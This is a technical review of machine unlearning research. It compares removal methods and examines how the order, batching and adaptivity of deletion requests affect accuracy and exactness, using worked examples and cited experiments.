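With a moderate noise setting and the largest deletions, DeltaGrad had the largest error on all six datasets. Fisher and Influence performed about equally well on COVTYPE and HIGGS, while Influence was both more accurate and faster on the digits. The photographs and EPSILON have the most features. On the photographs, the fastest settings of Influence ran 20 times as fast as retraining, with an error of 1.17%. Fisher's error was almost the same, at 1.16%, but it ran at only 0.4 times the speed of retraining. On EPSILON, the fastest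 settings of Influence ran 2.5 times as fast as retraining with an error of 1.2%, and Fisher ran 1.3 times as fast with an error of 0.3%, so an owner of similar data would have to choose between speed and accuracy.

DeltaGrad's last place is weak evidence of how well it handles hard removals. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis varied the noise with nothing removed, DeltaGrad already lost the most accuracy and Influence lost the least. Much of the ranking therefore comes from accuracy lost to noise before any data is removed. The same noise setting also means something different in each method, so equal settings don't guarantee equal privacy.

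They did not repeat this comparison under uniform removal, arguing that it would show little about the methods. That is fair for test accuracy, since a method that did nothing would also have scored well. But it leaves open whether Fisher, Influence and DeltaGrad would rank in the same order under uniform removal.

### How a method can beat retraining

He and colleagues modified the Newton step so that it removes some points less thoroughly than others. They first estimate how much each point contributes to performance. A harmful point gets weight 1 in the update, which removes its influence in the usual way. A point estimated to contribute nothing gets weight 0, so removing it doesn't change the parameters. A helpful point gets a weight of at most one half, with more helpful points getting smaller weights.

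They compared this with retraining, the ordinary Newton step and two other removal methods over 15 rounds, removing 1,000 random points in each. The main synthetic dataset had 21,000 training points, so the 15 rounds removed about 71% of them. On average over 100 runs, retraining and the unweighted methods gradually lost accuracy. The weighted method gained accuracy when it used a nearest-neighbour measure to value points, but did worse than the alternatives when it valued them by leaving out one point at a time. The nearest-neighbour version also did better than the alternatives on a table of credit records.

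Accuracy above the retraining baseline is a warning sign. The method scores higher because it leaves much of the helpful points' influence in the model, which is what people asked to have removed. The nearest-neighbour values also depend on distances to the test set, so the test data influenced what the model kept. He and colleagues provide a certificate, but it covers a copy of the model with added noise, and they suggest using the version without noise for predictions. Every removal request in the experiment was random, so the results don't show how the methods would rank if the most valuable points left first. That would be a more interesting test, because those are the points whose influence the method is designed to preserve most.

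### A removal rule that costs time

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2021) tested DaRE, a random forest built for exact removal, with a removal rule designed to make updates slow. Each decision tree sorts records through a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, and ends in a prediction. DaRE stores counts for a sample of candidate questions at each point in the tree. When a record is removed, DaRE updates the counts and rebuilds the part of the tree below that point only if a different question now separates the classes better. Rebuilding takes longest near the top, where every question affects many records, so one version of DaRE picks the top questions at random and rarely has to change them. The greedy version picks the best available question at every point.

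The experiments covered 13 real datasets and one synthetic one, with five repeats. Brophy and Lowd removed records either at random or by a rule called worst-of-1000. For each removal under that rule, they drew 1,000 candidates and took the one that would force the most rebuilding. They measured speed as the number of records DaRE could remove in the time of one full retraining, and averaged it over the datasets with a geometric mean:

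| Version of DaRE | Random removal | Worst-of-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 257 | 52 |
| Random top, 0.1% tolerance | 366 | 79 |
| Random top, 0.25% tolerance | 494 | 102 |
| Random top, 0.5% tolerance | 681 | 139 |
| Random top, 1% tolerance | 1,272 | 263 |

The harder removal rule slowed every version by a factor of nearly five, greatly reducing the speed benefit, but their average ranking by speed stayed the same.

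Brophy and Lowd also report that DaRE typically sacrifices less than 1% of predictive performance. They measured this loss before removing any data, by comparing the version with random top questions against the greedy version, both trained on all the data. The figure therefore doesn't show that accuracy stays within 1% after thousands of removals, under worst-of-1000 or any other order. The loss was also partly fixed in advance, because the tolerances in the table limit how much they allowed the random questions to reduce performance during tuning. On Higgs, with a tolerance of 0.25%, the test error rose by 0.5%.

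Brophy and Lowd prove that DaRE's removal is exact, so the removal error needs no such measurement. The missing measurement is the accuracy lost from having less data. Worst-of-1000 selects records by how much retraining they cause, and a record that forces a large part of a tree to be rebuilt may matter little for the tree's predictions. It is unknown whether removing records in this order lowers accuracy more than removing them in a random order.

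### Rankings under random, class-specific and adversarial removal

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether the removal rule changes the accuracy ranking. It compares seven methods on the Adult dataset, using a small neural network and five random seeds. SISA and AmnesiacML prepare for removal during training, while the other five adjust the trained network. One of these, AGU, changes each parameter in proportion to how strongly it responds to the forget set. The paper's own method, SRAGU, does the same but limits changes in layers whose weights look unstable.

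They removed 10% of the data at random, from one class, or by an "adversarial" rule. The adversarial rule takes the examples whose individual slopes of the loss align best with the average slope, as a rough sign of influence on the model. In a separate experiment they removed 30% by the same kind of rule. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Random, 10% | One class, 10% | Adversarial, 10% | Adversarial, 30% |
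|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.33 | 88.29 | 87.27 | 92.60 |
| SRAGU | 85.25 | 85.19 | 85.14 | 83.40 |
| AGU | 84.91 | 84.67 | 84.51 | 82.52 |
| SalUn | 84.48 | 84.25 | 84.01 | 82.87 |
| Boundary | 84.39 | 84.15 | 83.91 | 81.36 |
| SCRUB | 84.34 | 84.11 | 83.87 | 82.70 |
| AmnesiacML | 84.21 | 83.97 | 83.72 | 81.25 |
| SISA | 84.12 | 83.89 | 83.65 | 82.68 |

At 10% removal, the seven methods rank in the same order under all three rules, although adjacent methods in the middle of the ranking often differ by less than the spread between seeds. At 30%, AGU drops from second to fifth and SISA climbs from last to fourth. Both adversarial columns use the same kind of rule, so the amount removed is the more likely reason for the change.

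When 10% of the data is removed, SRAGU's accuracy gap to retraining is 4.08 percentage points under random removal and 2.13 under adversarial removal. The gap shrinks because retraining loses 2.06 points of accuracy from one order to the other, while SRAGU loses only 0.11. Judged by the gap alone, adversarial removal looks like the easiest order, although it is the hardest. An updated model that still carries some influence from the removed data could produce the same pattern.

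There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers, however. On Adult, the retrained model's accuracy is 87.27% after adversarial removal of 10% of the records and 92.60% after removal of 30%. Removing three times as many supposedly influential records should not make the model more accurate, let alone by over 5 points, and Partohaghighi and colleagues offer no explanation. The formula they print for AGU and SRAGU, which may contain a misprint, also changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the forget set, which would train the model further on the data it is meant to forget.

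In their results on CIFAR-10 photographs, the changes in ranking between removal rules can't safely be credited to the rules, because the ranking also changes a lot between two tables that use the same rule. One table covers four adversarial rules, each used to remove 10% of the photographs. SRAGU was the most accurate of the seven methods under three of them, including the influence rule, where SISA came second and AGU last. When the photographs with the highest loss were removed first, SISA came first, AGU second and SRAGU third. Another table covers the influence rule with the same photographs, network and removal percentage, but there AGU is second and SISA last. The retrained model scores 74.25% in one table and 67.91% in the other.

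## If the same points are removed, does their order still matter?

In the earlier examples, class-by-class removal lowered accuracy more than random removal because, partway through, the two sequences had removed different points. To isolate the path effect, an experimenter starts from one trained model and one forget set, then runs the removal method through the whole set in several orders, with the same settings, unlearning seed and number of updates. All the runs finish with the same retained data and so share one retraining baseline. If two of them differ by 2 percentage points in final accuracy, their accuracy gaps also differ by 2 points. Halfway through, the runs have usually removed different points, so a comparison there would include the set effect again.

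### Why exact removal ignores the order

Retraining uses only the retained data, so the order of the removal requests can't affect it. Two retrained models may still differ by chance, but they could also differ if the requests came in the same order.

Some models, such as the binned design by Tavory and colleagues, allow exact updates without retraining because they depend on the data only through sums and counts. The simplest case is a mean. If $n$ points have mean $m$, removing $a$ and then $b$ gives

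$$m_a = \frac{nm - a}{n-1}, \qquad m_{ab} = \frac{(n-1)m_a - b}{n-2} = \frac{nm - a - b}{n-2}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the last expression. For example, the points 2, 4, 9 and 13 have a mean of 7. Removing 2 moves the mean to 8.67, and removing 13 then moves it to 6.5. Removing 13 first moves the mean to 5, and removing 2 then moves it to the same 6.5.

A small shortcut can make the result depend on the order of removal. The exact update moves the mean away from the removed point, $m_a = m + (m-a)/(n-1)$, with a divisor that shrinks at each removal. If a developer keeps the divisor fixed at 4, removing 2 and then 13 gives 7.06, while removing 13 and then 2 gives 6.38. The correct result is 6.5 in either order.

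### Two steps of gradient ascent

The shortcut is a simple case of gradient ascent, a common removal method for neural networks. Training moves the parameters down the slope of the loss on each example. Gradient ascent moves them up the slope for the examples in the forget set, to undo the effect of training.

Let $\theta$ be the starting parameter and $h$ the step size. Write $g_a$ and $H_a$ for the first and second derivatives of the loss on point $a$, both taken at $\theta$, and likewise for $b$. The step for $a$ moves the parameter to $\theta + hg_a$. At that new position, the slope of the loss on $b$ is no longer $g_b$ but approximately $g_b + hH_b g_a$. Taking the step for $b$ from there gives

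$$\theta_{ab} \approx \theta + h(g_a + g_b) + h^2 H_b g_a.$$

The other order gives the same expression with $a$ and $b$ swapped, so the difference between the end points is

$$\theta_{ab} - \theta_{ba} \approx h^2\,(H_b g_a - H_a g_b).$$

The terms in $h$ cancel because the order of addition doesn't matter. The rest comes from each step changing the slope that the next step follows. The formula also holds for models with many parameters, where $g$ is a vector and $H$ a matrix.

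For example, let the loss on $a$ be $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and the loss on $b$ be $2(\theta+1)^2$, where $\theta$ starts at 0 and $h = 0.1$. The slopes are $\theta - 1$ and $4(\theta+1)$, and the second derivatives are 1 and 4.

| Order | Slope for the first step | Position after it | Slope for the second step | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | −1 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.34 |

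The formula gives $0.01 \times (4 \times (-1) - 1 \times 4) = -0.08$, which is exactly the difference, because the losses are quadratic.

To see which end point is better, suppose the retained points have a total loss of $5(\theta - 0.3)^2$. The slopes of all three losses then add up to zero at $\theta = 0$, so training on all the data would have ended there, and retraining without $a$ and $b$ would give 0.3. One removal order stops 0.04 short of 0.3 and the other goes 0.04 past it. A single step using both original slopes would land exactly on 0.3, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

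A difference in parameters does not necessarily change accuracy. If $\theta$ were a cut-off on a measurement with a standard normal distribution, the two models would label differently only the cases between 0.26 and 0.34, which are about 3% of the total. Accuracy would change by less than 3 percentage points if some of the changed labels became right and others wrong.

Smaller steps don't necessarily reduce the effect of order. With half the step size and two steps per point, finishing $a$ before starting $b$ gives 0.292, and the reverse order gives 0.383, so the difference grows slightly, to 0.09. Alternating between the points halves the difference to 0.045, but a method that completes each request before the next one arrives can't alternate.

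With more than two points, every pair contributes a term:

$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta + h\sum_i g_i + h^2 \sum_{i \text{ before } j} H_j g_i.$$

A point's slope appears in the double sum once for every point removed after it, so the slope of the last point doesn't appear. This is a reason to remove points with steep slopes last, as long as their second derivatives aren't just as extreme.

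### Choosing an order for the forget set

In *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026) sorted the forget set by predictive uncertainty (how unsure the model is about each example) and processed the most certain examples first. They compared this with gradient ascent on the same examples in random order, using the same optimisation budget. The tests covered image classification, with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and text classification.

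The sorted order was consistently effective at removing the examples and preserved performance on the retained data better than the random order. Kumar and colleagues say this is because leaving the uncertain examples until later makes the parameters drift less early on, which is much what the double sum suggests. Sorting substantially improved plain gradient ascent, which uses no retained data and so can't repair damage as it goes. However, their main measure is performance on retained data, which is weaker evidence than test accuracy.

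A related workshop paper, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), compares removal orders on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Different sorting rules, based on uncertainty, loss or gradient size, led to opposite extremes in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Random orders reached those extremes only by chance, and their results had high variance. A single run in random order is therefore a poor guide to how gradient ascent will affect a model.

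Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*, had earlier proposed removing examples in groups, from "hard" to "easy". Confusingly, a hard example here is one with a low loss. The model is usually sure about low-loss examples, so the two proposals roughly agree on which to remove first.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much damage the "easy" examples can do. They picked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs whose presence in the training data an outsider could detect especially reliably, which goes with high loss, and compared them with 100 random ones. Gradient ascent lowered the original model's validation accuracy from 94.59% to 94.38% when applied to the random photographs, and to 86.86% when applied to the detectable ones. Retraining gave about 95.3% in both cases, so nearly all of the difference was removal error. The experiment compared different forget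 sets, not different orders of one set, but it suggests why an owner might want to process such examples last.

The owner can sort the forget set only when all of it is available at once. If requests arrive one at a time and the owner has to act on each promptly, the owner must handle them in the order they arrive. A result from sorted gradient ascent then overstates how well the method would do in practice.

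### Five orders on an image generator

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of request order in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and they sometimes reproduce individual training images. The researchers aimed to remove such images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates pictures from text prompts.

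Jeong and colleagues removed the same 30 target images one at a time in five different orders. They then generated 16 pictures from each target's prompt. A removal counted as successful if none of the 16 was a memorised copy and their average quality score reached a set minimum, which prevents a method from succeeding by ruining the model. Success therefore measures both forgetting and usefulness, and isn't comparable with a classifier's test accuracy.

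| Method | Success over five orders (%) | The same in images, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 74.7 ± 14.6 | 22.4 ± 4.4 |
| ReTrack | 85.3 ± 9.3 | 25.6 ± 2.8 |
| Jeong and colleagues' method | 90.7 ± 2.8 | 27.2 ± 0.8 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. SISS trains on a weighted mixture of retained and target images, while ReTrack steers generation from a target image towards similar retained images. The new method is ReTrack with an added penalty. After each removal, it records how the model's responses changed and penalises later updates that would reverse that change.

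The order seems to matter most for SISS, where the standard deviation is more than four images out of 30, although five runs give only a rough estimate of it. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues removed 48 images in three different orders, and SISS's success rate was 87.5 ± 4.2%, a much smaller spread. Repeating one order with different unlearning seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the order and how much from chance.

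Tests on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, suggest that the choice of images to remove matters more than the order of removal. The tests measured image quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. When the same 50 images were removed in five different orders, the standard deviation of FID was 4.8 for SISS and 2.4 for ReTrack. Over three runs in which both the images and their order changed, it was 31.1 for SISS and 9.5 for ReTrack.

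The order can also affect which images stay removed. The first image removed goes through 49 later updates, while the last goes through none. On the portraits, Jeong and colleagues measured how closely the model's output resembled each removed image right after its removal and again after the last removal. The average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.48 for ReTrack and from 0.35 to 0.44 for the new method. Two orders could therefore produce equally good pictures overall but leave different people's images partly recoverable.

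### One large removal or many small ones

The length of a removal sequence can also harm a model, whatever the order. An experimenter can measure this by removing the same points all at once and in many small requests, then comparing the results. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by removing 20 classes either together or one by one, with ten random choices of classes. The one-by-one runs used the same fixed order for every method, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of order.

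None of the removal methods could use the retained photographs. DELETE trains the network to reproduce its original outputs on the removed classes, but with those classes masked out. Random labelling trains it on wrong labels for the removed photographs. DISCERN, the researchers' own method, generates artificial data to stand in for the retained classes. The table gives test accuracy on the 80 remaining classes, for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ResNet18):

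| Method | ViT, all at once (%) | ViT, one by one (%) | ResNet18, all at once (%) | ResNet18, one by one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.4 | 86.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DELETE | 84.8 | 2.5 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Random labelling | 84.3 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 35.4 |
| DISCERN (confidence version) | 85.8 | 78.3 | 48.6 | 26.9 |

Retraining gave almost the same accuracy whether the classes were removed together or separately, as expected, because the retained data were the same. On the transformer, DELETE came within 1.6 points of retraining when it removed the classes together, but was barely better than guessing when it removed them separately. With separate removal, accuracy was still 76.6% after five requests but had fallen to 25.3% after ten, so a test with only five requests would have given little warning of the decline.

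The one-by-one schedule also runs the removal procedure 20 times, which can involve many more updates. The experiment shows that handling separate requests this way damages the model, but it doesn't establish whether the damage comes from splitting the removal or from the extra training. DISCERN performed best on the transformer but had no such advantage on the convolutional network, where every method deteriorated badly.

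Splitting a removal is not always so harmful. In *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023) studied neural networks that estimate the answers to database queries, such as how many rows meet a condition. They used three tables, with 48,000, 580,000 and 11 million rows, and deleted data both all at once and in sequence. They conclude that removal can work well with smaller or larger batches. Most of their methods kept training on the remaining rows, so the network had a chance to recover after each deletion. Gradient ascent, which uses only the deleted rows, badly reduced accuracy on queries about the remaining rows even after a single large deletion.

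Kurmanji and colleagues also found a task on which these effects would not be visible. They trained a classifier on artificial records generated by each updated network. After a deletion made in one step, all the methods whose results they reported performed about equally well, and so did a network they hadn't updated, because the deletion had barely changed the relationships between columns. A sequence of such deletions could look harmless for the same reason.

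### Why some errors fade and others grow

Whether a long sequence is harmful depends on what each update does to the error left by earlier ones. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the updated and retrained models after request $k$. In a simple model, each update multiplies the inherited error by $\rho$ and adds a new error $s$:

$$e_k = \rho e_{k-1} + s.$$

If the error starts at zero and $\rho = 0.5$, it never exceeds $2s$, however many requests arrive. With $\rho = 1$, it reaches $300s$ after 300 requests, and with $\rho = 1.01$, it reaches about $1{,}900s$. Testing one removal measures $s$ but not $\rho$.

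Gradient ascent can easily have a $\rho$ above 1. In the two-loss example, a step for $a$ multiplies the distance between any two starting positions by 1.1, and a step for $b$ multiplies it by 1.4. Newton steps that use the retained data, as Fisher's do, instead correct most of the inherited error. Close to the target, the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it.

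*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* calculates how many Newton steps each deletion needs in models such as logistic regression, when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of training points. The owner adds noise to each updated model before publishing it. If the owner may also keep the noise-free version, one step per deletion is enough to certify each published model separately, and two are enough to certify the whole series together. If the owner must continue from the noisy published version, these numbers rise to two and three, respectively. With these settings, the extra loss on new cases compared with retraining shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

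The experiments used logistic regression with 1,200 training points and 300 parameters, and deleted 300 points one at a time. In the strictest setting, the model was on average 2.8 units from the retrained one just before the last update, mostly because of the publication noise. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 0.12, and the finished update reduced it to about 0.00002. The procedure partly enforces this precision, since it continues until the slope of the loss is small enough. In a separate set of 3,000 deletions, only 14 needed more than the planned number of steps.

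This kind of accuracy also limits the path effect. If every final model, before noise, is within a distance $\tau$ of the retrained one, any two orders of the same deletions produce models within $2\tau$ of each other before noise. The experiments used $\tau = 1/1{,}200$. The theorems on the number of steps assume an order fixed independently of the data, so they don't cover class-by-class removal. The stopping rule still works in that case, but the updates might take longer.

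*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid carrying error from one update to the next. Its method, SAFE, starts every update from the original model and takes a single step based on everything removed so far. Because the step depends mainly on sums over the removed points, the order of past requests has little effect. The weakness is that this single step has to account for a growing set of removed points.

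The test of SAFE used ten seeds and 20 requests, each to remove 400 random training images. On CIFAR-10, SAFE's test accuracy averaged 88.3% over the 20 requests, compared with 91.2% for retraining and 87.0% for the next-best removal method. Another method averaged 23.3%. These averages don't show whether the gap to retraining widened over the sequence. Because the requests were random, the test also provides little evidence of how SAFE would perform with a sorted order.

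Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the total error over $T$ requests, using a measure that combines performance on the retained data with forgetting. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T} + V_T$, where $V_T$ is the total distance the retrained model moves across those requests. The order can change $V_T$ even when the start and end are fixed. In the example with the mean, the exact answer moves a total of 3.83 units if 2 is removed first, compared with 3.5 if 13 is removed first. A sequence that empties one class and then another can make the retrained model move farther than a random sequence would, which leaves more room for error in any method that tries to follow it.

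### The order of the original training

The order in which a model learned its data can also matter, even when the removal procedure is identical. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then removed the same dataset from each model with methods that use only the forget set. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by over 20% between training orders. The models were generally slowest to forget the dataset when they had learned it last. Training order is a separate variable from removal order, so an experiment on removal order should start every run from the same trained model.

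## What if each request depends on how the model has already changed?

A removal sequence is adaptive if the updated models influence later requests. Otherwise it is non-adaptive. Almost every sequence so far is non-adaptive, because an experimenter could have written it down before the first removal. The exception is the worst-of-1000 rule for random forests, where Brophy and Lowd looked at the current trees before each pick.

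Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate the difference with two people. Alice uses a public language model whose owner carries out every removal request immediately. She sees no reason to make a request until, after several updates, the model starts to repeat her personal information. Her request to remove it is adaptive because it responds to a change in the model. Bob tries a model from a company that collects everyone's requests, processes them together and then publishes the final version. He finds nothing about himself, so he makes no request. If the final version does reveal his information, it is too late for him to react.

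Bob's decision counts as non-adaptive here even though he looked at the original model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a non-adaptive sequence can't depend on any published model, including the original. The difference matters because seeing the original model just once can be enough to break a guarantee of exact removal.

### How one look at the model defeats SISA

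*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the parameters before each addition. After a removal, the affected model restarts from the last version saved before the removed point was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removal requests on a table of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, with accuracy less than 2 percentage points lower.

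SISA assigns points to shards at random. If people choose their requests without knowing the assignment, the points that remain are still spread at random, just as they would be after retraining with new shards. The proof that SISA's removal is exact depends on this.

Gupta and colleagues show how it fails with a dataset in which every point appears exactly twice. SISA splits the data into three shards, and each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for points in its shard and no answer for others. The two copies of a point are in different shards with probability 2/3, in which case two of the three models return the correct label and the majority vote is right. When both copies are in the same shard, only one model returns the label, and the other two outvote it.

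Suppose there are 300 such pairs. SISA labels about 200 of them correctly, and the requester asks to remove exactly those. Each of the roughly 100 remaining pairs has both copies in one shard, so the updated model gets every remaining point wrong. Retraining would assign the points to new shards and get about two thirds of them right. The chance that a new assignment would put both copies in the same shard for all 100 pairs is one in $3^{100}$. These accuracies are for retained data, but they would be the same for new cases identical to the remaining points. A method with no removal error on fixed sequences can therefore have an accuracy gap of about 67 percentage points when the requester has seen its predictions.

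The appendix to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* reports a less artificial test on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s. It replaces the lookup table with a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image, if one is close enough. This ensemble was about 91% accurate on test images before any removals. Over 200 trials, low accuracy on the remaining images was reliably more common after removing 200 or more correctly labelled images than after retraining. The researchers chose the cut-off for "low" that best separated the two settings, which makes the difference look somewhat stronger than it would with a cut-off fixed in advance.

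Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA with neural networks on three image datasets, this time letting the requester see each shard's model. Networks are often overconfident about images they trained on, so the requester guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. The requester then asked to remove the images guessed to be in half of the shards. Under retraining, the models from the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others in half of the runs. Over 300 runs per setting, SISA departed from that rate. The result shows the guarantee fails, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the whole ensemble loses.

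### Hiding the random choices

Retraining doesn't have this weakness, because it draws new random numbers after each request. Methods that use no random numbers, such as subtracting a removed point from a sum, don't have it either. For methods like SISA, Gupta and colleagues propose a repair based on differential privacy. The added noise limits how much the random choices behind any one shard can affect the published predictions, whereas it normally limits the influence of any one person's data.

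The owner fills each of $k$ shards independently, including each point with probability $1/k$, and answers each query with a noisy vote. The requester learns about these random choices only through the answers. If the requester learns little from them, the requests can depend only slightly on the choices. The choices are then nearly independent of the requests, as a new draw would be, so the guarantee for sequences fixed in advance still holds approximately.

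Every answer uses up some privacy, so the owner eventually has to retrain all the models on new shards. The number of predictions the owner can make before then is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon_0^2 \ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the privacy loss per prediction, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the total allowed. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, the owner can make only 22 predictions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In the image experiments, a modest amount of noise during training was enough to make their attack undetectable, and accuracy fell only modestly. A cleverer attack might still have worked.

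Even retraining can fail to protect privacy when requests are adaptive. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example in which an owner publishes the sum of three records: −2, 2 and a secret one that is either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number leaves. The secret record is deleted in both cases, but an observer can infer it from the new sum, which is 2 if the record was −1 and −2 if it was 1. Retraining is still the right baseline for accuracy.

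### Individual and collective requesters

Cianfarani and Cohen define a deletion requester as a rule $Q$ that chooses each point to remove:

$$u_t = Q(D, \theta_0, u_1, \theta_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, \theta_{t-1}).$$

Here $D$ is the original training data, $\theta_0$ the original model, $u_t$ the point removed at step $t$, and $\theta_t$ the model after that removal. A non-adaptive requester chooses points using only $D$ and $\theta_0$. In the worst-case test, the requester has a fixed number of removals and tries to raise the test error as much as possible.

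They also distinguish requesters by what each knows about other people's data. Individual requesters, such as participants in an anonymous medical study, each compute a score from their own data and the models they have seen, and the person with the highest score has their data removed first. Collective requesters, such as an authors' guild whose members vote on whether to withdraw their books, can use the whole training set.

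When the owner retrains the model, the best collective requester gains nothing by adapting its requests to earlier changes in the model. The final model depends only on which points remain, so a requester with full knowledge of the dataset and unlimited computing time can work out the most harmful set to remove before making any request. This holds for every learner and every measure of performance. It may not hold for SISA or approximate methods, because the updated models may reveal something that the dataset alone does not.

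Individuals can benefit from watching how the model changes. In the memorising learner from earlier, removals raise the error only when they eliminate a whole group. Individuals know how common each group is among future cases, but not how many training points it has. Adaptive individuals can tell from a drop in accuracy that a group has run out, and then choose the next group according to how many requests are left.

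Cianfarani and Cohen searched for a case where this helps and found one with three groups, two with about 41% of cases each and one with about 18%. The training set has 50 points on average, and the requesters can remove 40. They start with one of the large groups. If it turns out to have few points in the training set, they move on to the other large group. Otherwise, they switch to the 18% group, which they are more likely to finish removing. The best fixed order raises the error by about 31 percentage points on average and the adaptive one by about 33, a ratio of 1.064.

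Knowing the dataset can help more. Suppose two groups each make up half of future cases, and each has 500 training points on average. The requester can remove 500 training points. Each group has roughly a 50% chance of being small enough to eliminate, and eliminating one raises the error by 25 percentage points. Individuals pick a group without knowing its size, so they succeed about half the time and raise the error by 12.5 percentage points on average. A collective requester picks the smaller group and fails only if both are too large, which happens about a quarter of the time. The average rise is then 18.75 percentage points, 1.5 times as much.

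If the groups have 480 and 515 points, for example, a collective requester eliminates the group of 480. Individuals who pick the group of 515 leave 15 points behind, and the error doesn't rise. Adapting doesn't help them here because, once they have started on one group, switching would leave them fewer requests for a group they haven't touched.

Both ratios are lower bounds on the largest possible advantage, and they come from examples built to produce an advantage. Nobody has established an upper bound for either, and the advantage could be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

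### An adaptive requester on CIFAR-10

To test requesters on real images, Cianfarani and Cohen trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They removed 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and ran four trials. One requester removed images in random order, and another in a fixed order from the highest Data Shapley value to the lowest. A third, adaptive requester recalculated the values after each batch. With retraining, accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% for the random order, 81.6% for the fixed Shapley order and 62.7% for the adaptive one.

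The adaptive requester's large advantage is consistent with the theorem, even though this requester knows the whole dataset and the owner retrains. The theorem compares the best possible requesters, while ranking by Shapley value is only a rule of thumb. Recalculating the values partly corrects for near-duplicates, which a fixed ranking can't take into account. Under retraining, the resulting loss depends only on which data is removed, not on the order of removal.

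A much simpler order, chosen without looking at the model, might do as much damage. Each class has about 2,500 of the 25,000 photographs, so removing 9,000 class by class would eliminate three of the ten classes and more than half of a fourth. Accuracy could then be no higher than 70%, and with ordinary errors on the other classes it would probably be in the low 60s.

Adapting to the changed model helped only the Shapley requester. Cianfarani and Cohen also tried two other rules, one removing first the images that the model labelled most confidently and the other removing first those that an outsider could most easily identify as training data. With retraining, the adaptive versions of both rules did about as much damage as the fixed ones.

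### Why accuracy hardly fell under SCRUB

Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the experiment with two approximate methods. Relabelling, which trains the model further with random labels on the removed images, gave broadly the same pattern as retraining. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retained images and to differ from them on the removed ones. Accuracy with SCRUB rose after the first batch, probably because of the extra training, and then fell only slightly or not at all. The adaptive Shapley requester did more damage than the fixed one after about 3,000 removals, but the difference was much smaller than with retraining.

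SCRUB may be less safe than it looks. Its accuracy is 20 percentage points above retraining, which suggests that the model still benefits from the removed data, as with He and colleagues' weighted updates. Extra training could explain a small advantage, but is unlikely to explain one this large.

The adaptive SCRUB run may have removed different images than the retraining run did, because the requester chose them using Shapley values estimated from the current network's internal activations. Some of SCRUB's smaller drop in accuracy could come from removing images whose loss did less harm, so the 62.7% from retraining isn't the right baseline. To measure SCRUB's accuracy gap, an experimenter would have to retrain on the images that remained in the SCRUB run.

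Other tests of SCRUB give mixed evidence on how well it removes data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, SCRUB removed a whole CIFAR-10 class and almost exactly matched a retrained model's accuracy on both the removed and the retained data. But the researchers also measured how similar its internal representation of the removed class was to that of retrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1. SCRUB scored 0.52, lower than both the original model (0.58) and a separately retrained model (0.80). This difference doesn't prove that the removed data still influence the model, though.

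Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested for leftover information by training a new linear classifier on the network's internal features. The classifier recognised the removed class 75% of the time after SCRUB and 77% of the time after retraining, so this result is weak evidence against SCRUB. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a clearer problem. On Purchase-100 and Texas-100, two tabular datasets, running SCRUB for longer made it easier for an outsider to tell which records had been used in training.

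Cianfarani and Cohen call their experiment a proof of concept. It covers one dataset and one kind of network. They could not calculate exact Shapley values for the network, so they calculated them for a simpler nearest-neighbour classifier built on its features. This approximation may be why the fixed Shapley order did only slightly more damage than the random one. A version for individuals, who had to estimate their value from a separate sample of images, did less damage than random removal.

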